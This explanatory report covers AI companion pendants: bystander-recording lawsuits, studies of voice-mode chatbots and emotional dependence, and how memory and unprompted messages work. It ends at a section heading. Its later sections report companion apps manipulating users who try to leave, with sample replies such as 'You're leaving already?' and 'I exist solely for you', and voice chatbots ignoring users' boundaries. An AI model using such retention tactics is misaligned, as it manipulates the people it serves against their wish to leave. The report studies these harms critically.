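Lawsuits over voice assistant recordings have gone better for people who never agreed to anything than for customers. The longest-running is *Garner v. Amazon*, filed in 2021 over Alexa recordings. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) distinguishes people who registered an Alexa device from people who live with one registered by somebody else. The judge found that Amazon had clearly disclosed that Alexa could activate accidentally, which ended most of the case, but he left some unregistered people with individual wiretap claims, as Grande (2026) reports in *Amazon Shakes Bulk Of Alexa Users' Secret Recordings Suit*.

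MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reports that in 2025 a judge refused to let unregistered household members seek state wiretap damages as a class, because they had no method for working out how many times Alexa had recorded each of them without authorisation. They must therefore sue individually. Bystanders recorded by a pendant would have the same difficulty, and it would be greater for strangers on a bus than for housemates. In May 2026 Amazon opposed an attempt to revive a class consumer claim, according to the latest entry in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2021).

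Bystanders may also struggle to show that they were harmed. In July 2026 a court dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini reading private messages because the plaintiffs couldn't identify any personal information it had accessed, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. The judge in the Otter case accepted that recording, transcribing and keeping a private conversation without consent could be an injury in itself, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). But she found that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, as Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports. A recorded guest would therefore have a stronger claim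 if he pointed to what he said in a specific conversation than if he objected to recording in general.

Other claims concern voiceprints, measurements of pitch, tone and rhythm that can identify a speaker. Illinois requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before collecting them. In *Cruz v. Fireflies*, filed in December 2025, Katelin Cruz alleges that the Fireflies meeting assistant made a voiceprint of her at a non-profit's online meeting, although she had no account and had signed nothing. Barnes & Thornburg reported in August 2026 that no court had ruled on the merits.

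The Fireflies theory could apply to any pendant that labels who said what. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns that software may create a legally protected identifier when it attributes speech to a particular person. The maker of a device that only separates "speaker 1" from "speaker 2" within one conversation has a better argument than the maker of one that recognises Daniel again next month. Consent again matters a great deal. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, a judge dismissed a voiceprint suit against Meta because the plaintiff had agreed to the company's use of personal data when opening an account, whereas Daniel has no account with the pendant's maker.

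Amazon also faces a voiceprint case in Illinois, over Alexa's voice ID. A judge has certified a class of 1.2 million people, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025). The case had not settled by October 7, 2026, and the parties had mediation scheduled for October 29, according to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025).

*Bartone v. Meta* is the case that deals most directly with bystanders. Buyers of Meta's AI glasses sued in March 2026, alleging that the company advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy" while contractors in Kenya viewed intimate footage. On August 31 the plaintiffs amended the complaint to add people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports their argument that a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed still hasn't agreed to what the company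 does with the footage. Meta disputes the allegations and says it filters the data to remove identifying information. The suit is now consolidated, and the bystander class is still only proposed, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*.

Much of *Bartone* concerns pictures, which a pendant doesn't take, but the argument about agreeing to one thing and getting another also applies to sound. In a newer suit that is closer to the pendant's case, a wearer alleges that his Meta glasses recorded conversations when he hadn't said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

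### What bystanders notice and want

Most bystander research concerns devices other than pendants. Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014), in *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses for Recording and Privacy-Mediating Technologies*, interviewed 31 people in cafés about an augmented-reality device that someone nearby was wearing. Most were indifferent or negative. Their views depended partly on what they were doing at the time, and they were interested in being asked for permission before being recorded and in devices that could block recording. People would probably be less relaxed about being recorded at a private dinner than in a café.

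For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users. They found tension between the person who managed the speaker and that person's housemates and visitors. Owners rarely used the privacy controls, so housemates can't count on owners to protect them. Both samples are small, so they are better evidence of what people worry about than of how common those worries are.

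Most makers rely on a light to show that a device is recording. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee, Egelman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people noticed the light beside a laptop's webcam. Of the participants working on the computer, 45% noticed it, compared with only 5% of those sitting in front of the laptop with a task on paper. A dinner guest looking at faces and food may also miss a light on someone's wrist.

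The BBC interviewed women whom men had secretly filmed with Meta glasses, and none said she had noticed the recording light, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026). This is weak evidence of how often people miss the light, since a woman who noticed it might have walked away. The BBC also found videos showing how to cover or disable the light, although Meta says the camera won't work when it is covered. Even a visible light has limited value on a pendant that listens all day, because the light never changes.

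### Announcements, muting and device-free rooms

A spoken announcement suits a device with no screen, and it reaches people who can't see an indicator light. "I'm listening and I keep notes" takes three seconds to say, but the device would need to repeat it for late arrivals, which would soon become tiresome. The wording also matters. Bleicher and Landis describe a suit against SoundHound, whose AI answers restaurant phones. The plaintiff heard that her call "will be recorded" but argues that this notice didn't disclose that an outside AI company would use her words for its own purposes.

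Asking in person is better, but it can be awkward. In *AI devices that see, listen and record*, Eadicicco describes wearing a Bee wristband, a Plaud recorder and Meta glasses for several months and asking permission to record. Asking felt natural at networking events but odd at a board game night, the kind of casual setting companion devices are meant for. The devices often ended up in a drawer.

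Automatic muting would remove the need to ask people whether they mind being recorded. The pendant would store a model of Nadia's voice and discard speech that didn't match. It would still have to analyse every voice briefly, which could raise the voiceprint problem again unless the analysis stays on the device and is deleted immediately. It would also make mistakes when people talk over each other. Nadia's own speech can reveal a good deal about other people, too. If she says "They're letting you go in March?", the recording suggests that Daniel is losing his job, even without his reply. Even so, muting would be a sensible default because it protects people who don't know the device is there, which no light or announcement can do.

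Banning devices from a room works where somebody can enforce the ban. During a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a judge threatened to hold Mark Zuckerberg's team in contempt for wearing Meta glasses in court, according to Riveros Gomez and Spector. A clinic or support group could make a similar rule. A host could too, but only if he knew that a guest's necklace contained a microphone.

### Partners and employers

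All of these measures depend on the wearer meaning well and the other person being able to object. A controlling partner could use a pendant's searchable transcripts to check who visited and what they talked about. Under one-party consent, he may record every argument he takes part in, but he may not leave the device in the kitchen to record other people's conversations while he is out. The same rule lets a victim record threats. California has a stricter rule but makes an exception for gathering evidence of domestic violence.

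The reported incidents tend to involve cameras. The *Bartone* complaint describes a man who left his glasses on a bedside table. His partner then came in and undressed in front of them without knowing they were recording, so she was exposed even if he hadn't intended it.

At work, the person who wants to record a conversation may also decide the pay of someone in it. LexisNexis' *Privacy Concerns About Smart Glasses Catch Legislators' Eyes* reports worries that employers could use smart glasses to monitor staff illegally. Epstein Becker Green doubts that consent is voluntary when an employee would have to interrupt a meeting to refuse it. Wearable recorders extend this problem to corridors and lunch tables, where staff don't expect to be recorded.

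### Phones already record, and some people need help remembering

Nadia's pendant records Daniel at dinner because she is wearing it, whereas a phone user has to decide to record a particular conversation. As a result, people with no wish to spy on anyone end up holding records of their friends. Defenders of these devices can fairly reply that anyone at the dinner could still record Daniel secretly with a phone, and that banning pendants wouldn't stop them.

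The case for memory aids is stronger. A wearer with a brain injury or early dementia might use a transcript to remember what a doctor said, and a deaf guest might follow the table's talk through live captions. Federal and California law make allowances for hearing aids, but those provisions cover hearing a conversation, not recording it. Captions that vanish after a minute would serve the deaf guest without leaving a record. Someone with memory loss needs the record, and may also forget to ask permission or to explain what the pendant does. A visible badge, or a relative who tells visitors about the device, would be more reliable than the wearer's memory. Most friends would probably agree at once if they knew why the wearer needed it.

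## How speech affects attachment to an AI

Unlike the guests at Daniel's dinner, Nadia chose to talk to her pendant. After her failed interview, a chatbot on her phone could have sent her the same comforting words as text. Speech adds tone and timing, and the concern is that these make people grow attached to an AI more easily than reading does. The evidence is mixed, and the largest experiment is harder to interpret than its headline results suggest.

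### Chained, turn-based and full-duplex voices

The oldest design chains three models. One turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third turns the reply into speech. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI now describes its responses as slow and stilted. The chain also loses prosody (the pitch, rhythm, loudness and tone of speech). Whether a user says "I'm fine" flatly or cheerfully, the language model receives the same two words. Compared with a text chatbot, a chained system adds a voice that suggests a sex, an age and a mood, but it can't adjust that mood to how the user sounds.

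A turn-based audio model is a single model that takes in and produces sound. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode is the best-known example. Because the model works on the audio itself, it replies faster and can in principle respond to a flat tone with a gentler one. However, it has to wait for the user to finish, which it judges by silence. A pause for thought or a background noise can look like the end of a turn, so the model sometimes talks over people who are still working out what to say.

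Full-duplex models such as GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, do not divide a conversation into turns. GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool such as web search, so it can say "mhmm" while someone is talking or stay silent when they need a moment. It can also pass a hard question to a stronger model and keep talking while it waits, which fills the long gap that made older systems sound like machines.

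These changes mostly concern timing, which people use to judge whether someone is listening. In OpenAI's own tests, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode after matched conversations of five to ten minutes. That is good evidence that the new design is more pleasant to talk to, but the conversations were too short to show whether people would become attached to the model over a month.

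A companion also needs a stable character. *CharDuplex* (2026) describes a full-duplex model trained to stay in character while handling pauses and interruptions. The model averaged 0.785 on a test of spoken role-play, 0.134 higher than PersonaPlex, another full-duplex model. Its largest gains over PersonaPlex were in keeping its personality and background knowledge consistent. The test doesn't measure how users feel about the character.

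### Does a voice make an AI seem more human?

Short responses such as "hm" can make people feel heard even when the machine isn't processing their words. In *Alexa as an Active Listener* (Cho, Motalebi and colleagues, 2022), 40 people talked to an Amazon smart speaker about their work and personal lives. For half of them, the speaker softly said "hm", "yeah", "go on" or "I see" after preset pauses of 7 to 50 seconds. The program could not detect or understand speech, but people who heard these responses rated the speaker's active listening 3.91 out of 10, compared with 2.56 from people whose speaker stayed quiet. One participant said it had responded "like it was a real person".

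The murmurs also irritated people, with irritation averaging 3.70 out of 10 with them and 2.25 without. One participant found an ill-timed "okay" jarring because she thought she had triggered something. The murmurs did not directly make people feel more supported, talk for longer or say more. The benefits for emotional support reported in the study's abstract come from a statistical analysis in which people who felt listened to also felt supported. This is weak evidence that one feeling caused the other, because someone who likes talking to a speaker might give high ratings on both questions.

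Cho and colleagues used random murmurs because Alexa was too slow to place them properly. A full-duplex model doesn't have that problem, so it may make users feel heard with less of the irritation. This experiment doesn't show whether that would also increase attachment.

Studies that compare whole conversations by voice and by text have found smaller differences than one might expect. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 people to four groups, who talked with an AI for about seven minutes. In three groups the AI played an older version of the participant, as text, a voice or a talking avatar. The fourth group talked with a neutral voice chatbot. All three versions of the older self made people feel more connected to their future selves than the neutral chatbot did, with no significant difference between the three. People's ratings of the AI's persuasiveness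 and their engagement with it didn't differ significantly by format either.

With about 23 people in each group, a study like this can reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.8 standard deviations, so it rules out a large effect of voice but not a modest one. The format did seem to change what people talked about. Career concerns made up 52.6% of the themes in text conversations, while people in voice and avatar conversations talked more often about the meaning and direction of their lives. A companion that prompts such reflection could become important to people even if they never rate it as more human than a chatbot.

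People also say more when they speak. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview people in Germany about migration policy by voice, by text or in whichever way the person preferred. People who spoke produced 609 words on average, compared with 300 for people who typed. Both groups rated the interviewer similarly.

Those ratings come only from people who finished, and participants who had to speak were more likely to give up. Participants who had a choice overwhelmingly chose to type, but those who chose to speak were especially keen on the AI interview afterwards. The two versions also ran on different OpenAI models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voice. Still, the results suggest that voice appeals strongly to a minority of people and puts off many others, and buyers of a talking pendant presumably belong to that minority.

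Words may matter more than any of these cues. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) tested an AI counsellor with a visible body in virtual reality. Some versions responded closely to what participants had said, and some copied their nonverbal behaviour. Responding to participants' words had the strongest effect on how empathetic the counsellor seemed. The experiment didn't compare speech with text, but it suggests that a pleasant voice can't make up for a reply that misses the point.

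### The 28-day ChatGPT trial

These experiments lasted minutes, and attachment usually takes longer to form. The best longer test is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and analysed results from 981 of them. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and its voice was Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based design.

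The researchers randomly assigned people to type, to speak to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or to speak to a voice with an engaging, expressive manner. They also randomly assigned each person one of three types of conversation, making nine groups in all. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

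The trial measured four outcomes by questionnaire, each as an average across several questions:

- Loneliness ran from 1 to 4 and started at an average of 2.22.
- Socialising with family and friends ran from 0 to 5 and started at 3.23.
- Emotional dependence, meaning a feeling of needing the chatbot and distress when separated from it, ran from 1 to 5. It averaged 1.45 after the first week.
- Problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes problems elsewhere in life, also ran from 1 to 5 and averaged 1.20 after the first week.

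Most participants had little or no dependence on the chatbot. Across all participants, use averaged 5.32 minutes a day. The average was 4.35 minutes for people who typed, 5.56 for those with the neutral voice and 6.16 for those with the engaging voice.

The main analysis compared people's scores at the end of the trial, adjusting for their earlier scores, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. The table shows the differences, and its last column gives the change associated with one extra standard deviation of daily use (about 2.7 minutes, inferred from the confidence intervals in the paper's appendix).

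| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | About 2.7 more minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.034 |
| Socialising (0–5) | +0.012 | +0.030 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.074 | −0.114 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.029 | −0.041 | +0.040 |

For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, contrary to what many critics of human-like AI would have predicted. But the differences were small. A difference of 0.04 in loneliness is about what we would see if one person in three answered one of the questionnaire's eight questions one step lower. The largest difference was in dependence among people who used the engaging voice, at about 0.16 standard deviations.

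Longer use was associated with worse scores on all four outcomes. In a second analysis, this pattern was steeper for the neutral voice than for text on two outcomes. People who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and showed more problematic use than people who typed for equally long. By these estimates, the neutral voice's advantage on problematic use disappears at roughly eight minutes a day.

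The type of conversation mattered about as much as the voice. Compared with people who could choose their topic, those given personal prompts were slightly lonelier (+0.032) but less dependent (−0.058) at the end. Among heavier users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. These results fit poorly with the idea that emotional talk creates dependence, and the researchers suggest that some people may come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and advice.

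The voice's apparent sex may matter too. The researchers gave each person in the voice groups a male- or female-sounding voice. In an exploratory analysis, people with a voice of the opposite sex ended up lonelier (+0.17) and more dependent (+0.16). Both figures are larger than any difference between voice and text. However, the results table labels the comparison as women with a male voice, so it may not apply to men, and it is one of dozens that the researchers ran. The effect should still be tested properly, because buyers of the new Friend can't choose or change its voice.

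### Was it the voice, or something else?

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show that talking to ChatGPT made anyone less lonely. Loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week across the participants, and so did socialising. Over four weeks, the fall in loneliness adds up to about twice the difference between voice and text, but the time of year could explain it.

The study also can't show that longer use made people lonelier. The researchers randomly assigned the voice but not how long people used the chatbot, and lonely people may simply have used it more. Both could also be true if lonely people use the chatbot more and then spend less time with other people. A trial that randomly assigned people to five or thirty minutes a day could help separate these explanations.

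Comparing voice and text users who spent the same time with the chatbot removes part of the effect of voice, because voice users generally spent more time with it. It also compares different sorts of people. Six minutes a day was average for people who spoke to the engaging voice, but someone who typed for that long was unusually keen for the text group. If keen users tend to be more dependent, this makes text look worse than it is.

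A rough calculation, which is only an illustration, shows how much this could matter:

1. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 1.81 minutes a day longer than people who typed, or about 0.67 standard deviations.
2. One standard deviation of use went with 0.106 more points of dependence, so the extra time corresponds to about 0.07 points.
3. With time held constant, the engaging voice went with 0.114 fewer points of dependence. Adding back the 0.07 leaves a difference of about 0.04.

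This calculation approximates the result the researchers would have got by leaving time out of their linear regression, which is the comparison that random assignment supports. It doesn't assume that time causes dependence. The same calculation reduces the engaging voice's advantage on loneliness from 0.034 to about 0.01 and turns its small advantage on socialising into a tiny disadvantage. A trial of this size can't distinguish any of the remaining differences from zero.

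The published significance levels also look too strong. The main regression table reports 4,896 degrees of freedom for 981 people, which suggests that the analysis counted each person five times, once for each survey. With about 327 people in each group, the standard error for the dependence result should be around 0.044, but the table gives 0.020. After correcting for this, the lower dependence with the engaging voice would still be statistically significant with time held constant, but neither voice's effect on loneliness would be. The neutral voice's worse results at high use would also no longer be significant. The link between longer use and dependence would remain significant by a wide margin.

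Other analyses in the paper support this reading. One, which followed people week by week, found no significant effect of either voice on any outcome. Another, which added dozens of personal characteristics, still found lower dependence with the engaging voice but no effect on loneliness.

Three features of the design add to the uncertainty:

- **Late starting scores.** The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week with the assigned chatbot. If the voice had an effect in that week, the analysis treated it as part of the person's starting point.
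- **Dropouts.** Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 were in the final analysis. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, who found that the same participants became more willing to discuss personal issues with AI, list the reasons. They include missed daily tasks, low use and typing to a chatbot that was meant for speech. If people who disliked the voice left more often, the voice groups would look better than they should.
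- **Different words.** The text chatbot gave empathetic responses in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People who typed also revealed more about themselves. The lower dependence among voice users may therefore have come from less emotional conversations and had little to do with sound.

Fang and colleagues suggest that people revealed more in text because typing is more discreet, especially in public. That would apply even more to a pendant, whose owner has to speak aloud. They also found that the voice versions ignored users' boundaries in 12% to 14% of messages, compared with 3% in text. One possible reason is that a turn-based voice cuts people off before they finish, which a full-duplex model should do less often.

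Some of the extra minutes people spent using voice may not reflect a greater wish to keep talking, because hearing a reply takes longer than reading it and the researchers had to estimate typing time from the messages. The trial gives little reason to think that a few minutes of voice a day harms people more than text, but it also gives only weak evidence that voice protects them.

### Voice in everyday ChatGPT use

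In its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that a human-sounding voice might encourage people to rely on the model emotionally. A companion study to the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at how people used ChatGPT when they were given no instructions. The researchers built 25 automatic classifiers, drawing partly on what testers had found when they probed GPT-4o for risks. Each classifier uses a language model to check whether a conversation contains a particular emotional cue, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

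Phang and colleagues ran these classifiers on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024. Most of the emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text, being assigned to voice did not clearly increase emotional cues. The researchers concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

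Consistent with this explanation, conversations with the older, chained voice triggered the classifiers slightly more often than those with Advanced Voice Mode. If more natural speech were the main cause, we would expect the reverse. However, Advanced Voice Mode was new at the time, and the researchers note that people may not have been used to it.

Self-selection doesn't remove the concern, because people who buy a companion pendant have chosen both voice and company. They may resemble the emotional voice users on ChatGPT more than the average trial participant. The trial shows roughly what happens when researchers assign voice mode to people who didn't ask for it, and nearly 70% of its participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before.

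Averages may also hide the users of greatest concern. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. Most rarely or never triggered a given classifier for emotional cues, but a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional cues stayed level or declined for most heavy users and became more common for a few. In a separate survey of 4,076 people, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did.

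In the trial, the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most similarly had significant increases in dependence and decreases in socialising. The most common assignment in that group was the engaging voice with no set topic, which is the closest of the nine conditions to a companion. This is only suggestive, because people weren't randomly assigned to be heavy users. But if a talking companion harms one owner in twenty, a comparison of group averages could easily miss the harm.

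### A few minutes on a phone is not an always-on device

No one in these studies wore a pendant. In the trial, people opened an app on most days because researchers had asked them to and were paying them $100 to finish. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Someone who wears a pendant for 14 hours can talk to it at any point in that time without taking out a phone, and the pendant may also start a conversation itself.

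We can't reliably extend the trial's results to longer use. If dependence kept rising at the same rate with time spent, a person who talked to the chatbot for an hour a day would score about two points higher on a scale that spans only four points. That is implausible, and the trial has no data at that level of use to test it. The link might level off once people have said what they wanted to say, or get stronger among people who have nobody else to talk to.

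The device might also be less absorbing than a phone in some situations. Its owner may be embarrassed to talk to it on the bus, and its background listening takes none of her attention. Attachment probably depends less on how many hours the microphone is on than on how often she talks to the device, what they talk about and whether she could have talked to a person instead.

Newer voices are another reason for caution, because the trial used a model that waited for its turn and sometimes interrupted, while GPT-Live can murmur agreement and wait through a pause. At launch, OpenAI promised to measure and monitor emotional reliance over the longer term. It rolled the new voice out gradually to people who already used the old one, and most of them wouldn't have chosen when to switch, so researchers could compare those who received it earlier with those who received it later. This could show whether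 more natural timing increases emotional reliance among people who talk to ChatGPT on their phones. A companion device would still need its own trial, with a control group that doesn't use one and enough heavy users to study separately.

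## Memory, unprompted messages and the end of a service

A companion device can bring up something it overheard last week and start a conversation itself. Both features help a relationship last from one conversation to the next, but the relationship also depends on a company that can change the companion, charge for its memory or close the service.

### How an overheard remark comes back

A language model doesn't carry anything over from one conversation to the next, so anything a companion seems to remember has to be in the text the model receives for each reply. Sending months of transcripts every time would be slow and expensive, so products usually store short summaries and send only the few that look relevant. Bee's app already produces summaries of this kind, as key takeaways from the day, as Forristal describes.

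The second half, retrieval, commonly works by comparing meanings. Software converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with what the owner has just said, finds the closest summaries and adds them to the text the model receives.

A remark of Nadia's might go through these steps:

1. On Tuesday she tells a colleague, "I can't wait for Mum to come, I just hope she doesn't ask about the interview." The pendant transcribes this correctly.
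2. That night a model condenses the day's transcript and writes, "Nadia is anxious about her mother's visit." It has kept the worry and dropped the pleasure.
3. The company deletes the transcript and keeps the summary.
4. A week later Nadia mentions that she is cleaning the flat for her mother. The software finds the summary because its meaning is close to what she said.
5. The model reads the summary and replies, "I know you've been dreading this visit. How are you holding up?"

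Nadia can object, but the system may only add her correction as a second note without replacing the first, and a later search could return either one. If she doesn't object, the question becomes part of the new transcript, and the next summary may repeat the mistake. A system could link each summary to the words it was based on, which would make errors easier to fix. But it would then have to keep those words for longer, which would somewhat reduce privacy.

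Roytburg (2025), in *I tried the viral AI ‘Friend’ necklace everyone’s talking about*, describes how the first Friend's memory both failed and worked over two weeks. She told it that her favourite colour was green, and a few days later it called her a "bright, happy yellow" person. After about a week and a half it forgot her name and apologised repeatedly for having called her Eva. But when she mentioned "that Irish guy", it immediately identified him as a man who had harassed her in a bar. One reviewer's experience can't show how common such errors are. An outsider also can't tell whether an error came from a wrong summary, a search that missed the stored detail or the model making something up.

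When a friend remembers a job interview and asks how it went, the question suggests that they care, because people tend to remember what matters to them. A database search can produce the same question without that attention. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists memory among seven capacities that make something seem able to think and act. The researchers surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. The more users saw an AI as able to think and act, the stronger its psychological impact on them tended to be. By the third week, these participants' view of the generic chatbot had started to resemble their view of their own companion. The researchers didn't test memory separately, so some of the apparent effect of being remembered may come from repeated contact.

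### When the device speaks first

Many things could trigger a message from a pendant that captures audio continuously, whereas a chatbot that waits to be opened leaves the timing to its user. The messages Roytburg received suggest some of these triggers. When she was quiet, Friend texted, "Still silent over there, Eva? Everything alright?" Loud places prompted similar questions. The device also commented on a friend's problems at work while the two women were discussing them, and wished Roytburg luck as she hurried between meetings. A stored date, such as a job interview, could also trigger a message.

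A simple system might send a message after a fixed period of silence. A more careful one would estimate how welcome and how disruptive a message would be, and speak only if the benefit was large enough. The designer has to choose that threshold, as with wake-word detection. If it is too low, the device pesters its owner, and if it is too high, the device hardly seems like company. This threshold is harder to test than a wake-word detector's, because a recording can show whether someone said the wake word but not whether they wanted comforting at that moment.

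The estimate also depends on the device hearing properly. Roytburg's partner broke up with her over the phone while she was wearing the pendant. Schiffmann had once given her this situation as an example of when people would pay any amount to talk to a companion that had been there. Afterwards she found texts from it saying the "vibe" felt intense and asking whether she was okay. When she asked it for advice, it had caught only "fragments" and asked her to explain.

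The Tom's Guide reviewer, who wore the first Friend for a week, had a better experience. Well-timed check-ins made her feel noticed, and she thought they might comfort someone who was lonely or homesick, although other messages didn't suit the situation. Both reviewers were testing a gadget for an article, so people who bought it for company may react differently. One text commented on praise from Roytburg's manager while she was still in the meeting, and the new Friend could make such a remark aloud.

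The company chooses how readily the device interrupts, and it has a commercial reason to make it interrupt more readily, since unprompted messages may keep owners wearing the device and paying for it. A trial could randomly vary how often devices speak first and measure owners' wellbeing as well as use, since more use alone wouldn't show that owners were better off.

### Does attachment theory apply to an AI?

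Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to other relationships. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that it also describes how people relate to AI companions. He looks for four signs of attachment: staying close to the attachment figure, feeling distress at losing it, turning to it for comfort (a "safe haven") and drawing confidence from it to do other things (a "secure base").

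De Freitas's evidence comes from phone and computer apps. In one interview study, 14 users of the companion app Replika talked to it daily, for minutes or hours at a time, and some kept it open while they worked. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated. He considers the evidence for a secure base the weakest of the four.

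An AI is an unusual safe haven because it is always available, while even a devoted friend sometimes sleeps or has a bad day. However, this depends on the service working, and De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates may make users anxious about the relationship.

People can also feel responsible for an AI. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) recounts how the sociologist Sherry Turkle observed this with the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet that died if its owner neglected it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) quotes a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence relied on their conversations and worried about what would happen to "her" without them. According to De Freitas, someone who leaves such a companion gives up a source of comfort and also abandons something that seems to need care.

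A common objection is that applying attachment theory to companion apps stretches a theory about people. An infant's caregiver provides real protection, whereas a companion app can't care about its user. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which also draws on attachment theory, calls these bonds "fundamentally parasocial", meaning one-sided. De Freitas points out that researchers already apply the theory to celebrities and objects. That makes the extension less unusual, but a theory that covers so many bonds is less informative about any one of them. Many people also keep their phones close and feel uneasy without them.

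Replika users' expectations of loss are better evidence for De Freitas's view. They expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet more than their companion, although they didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed. That fits a bond better than a habit, but these are active users' predictions rather than reports of actual loss. De Freitas also makes the testable prediction that increasing someone's attachment to an AI should make its displays of distress more effective at keeping them in a conversation.

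### What happens when people say goodbye

Some companion apps already display distress when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by sending 200 goodbyes to each. The language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four rounds of messages with the app, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

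The audit classed 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. It classed none of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, as manipulative, so a companion app can let people leave. The audit doesn't show that companies planned the manipulative replies, since some may come from role-play characters staying in character.

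The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 people, who each chatted by text with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The AI gave a randomly assigned reply, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (100-point scale) |
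|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

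The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages, but the curiosity reply kept people in the conversation only about 80 seconds longer than a neutral one. That is little time to lose in one conversation, but it could add up if it happened every day.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. In a third experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't require much of a relationship.

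De Freitas told Karpas that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation, though in his own data they rated the curiosity reply as more manipulative than a neutral one. The reply didn't make them any more inclined to stop using the app, so complaints and cancellations may give companies little reason to drop the tactic that works best.

All of this took place in text. Closing an app normally ends the exchange, but saying goodnight to a continuous-capture pendant ends only the conversation, because the microphone stays on and the device can speak again ten minutes later. The Tom's Guide reviewer found that Friend had no off button, so when she wanted a break she put it in her purse, still running. Roytburg's experience suggests that silence, which usually means someone has finished talking, can trigger a message, so a device like this could prolong contact even if the user never says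 goodbye.

One solution could be a device that treats a spoken goodbye as a command to stop all unprompted messages until the owner speaks to it again. A short tone could confirm that the device received the command. Researchers could then test whether owners feel freer to leave and whether they miss the check-ins.

### Paid memory and altered companions

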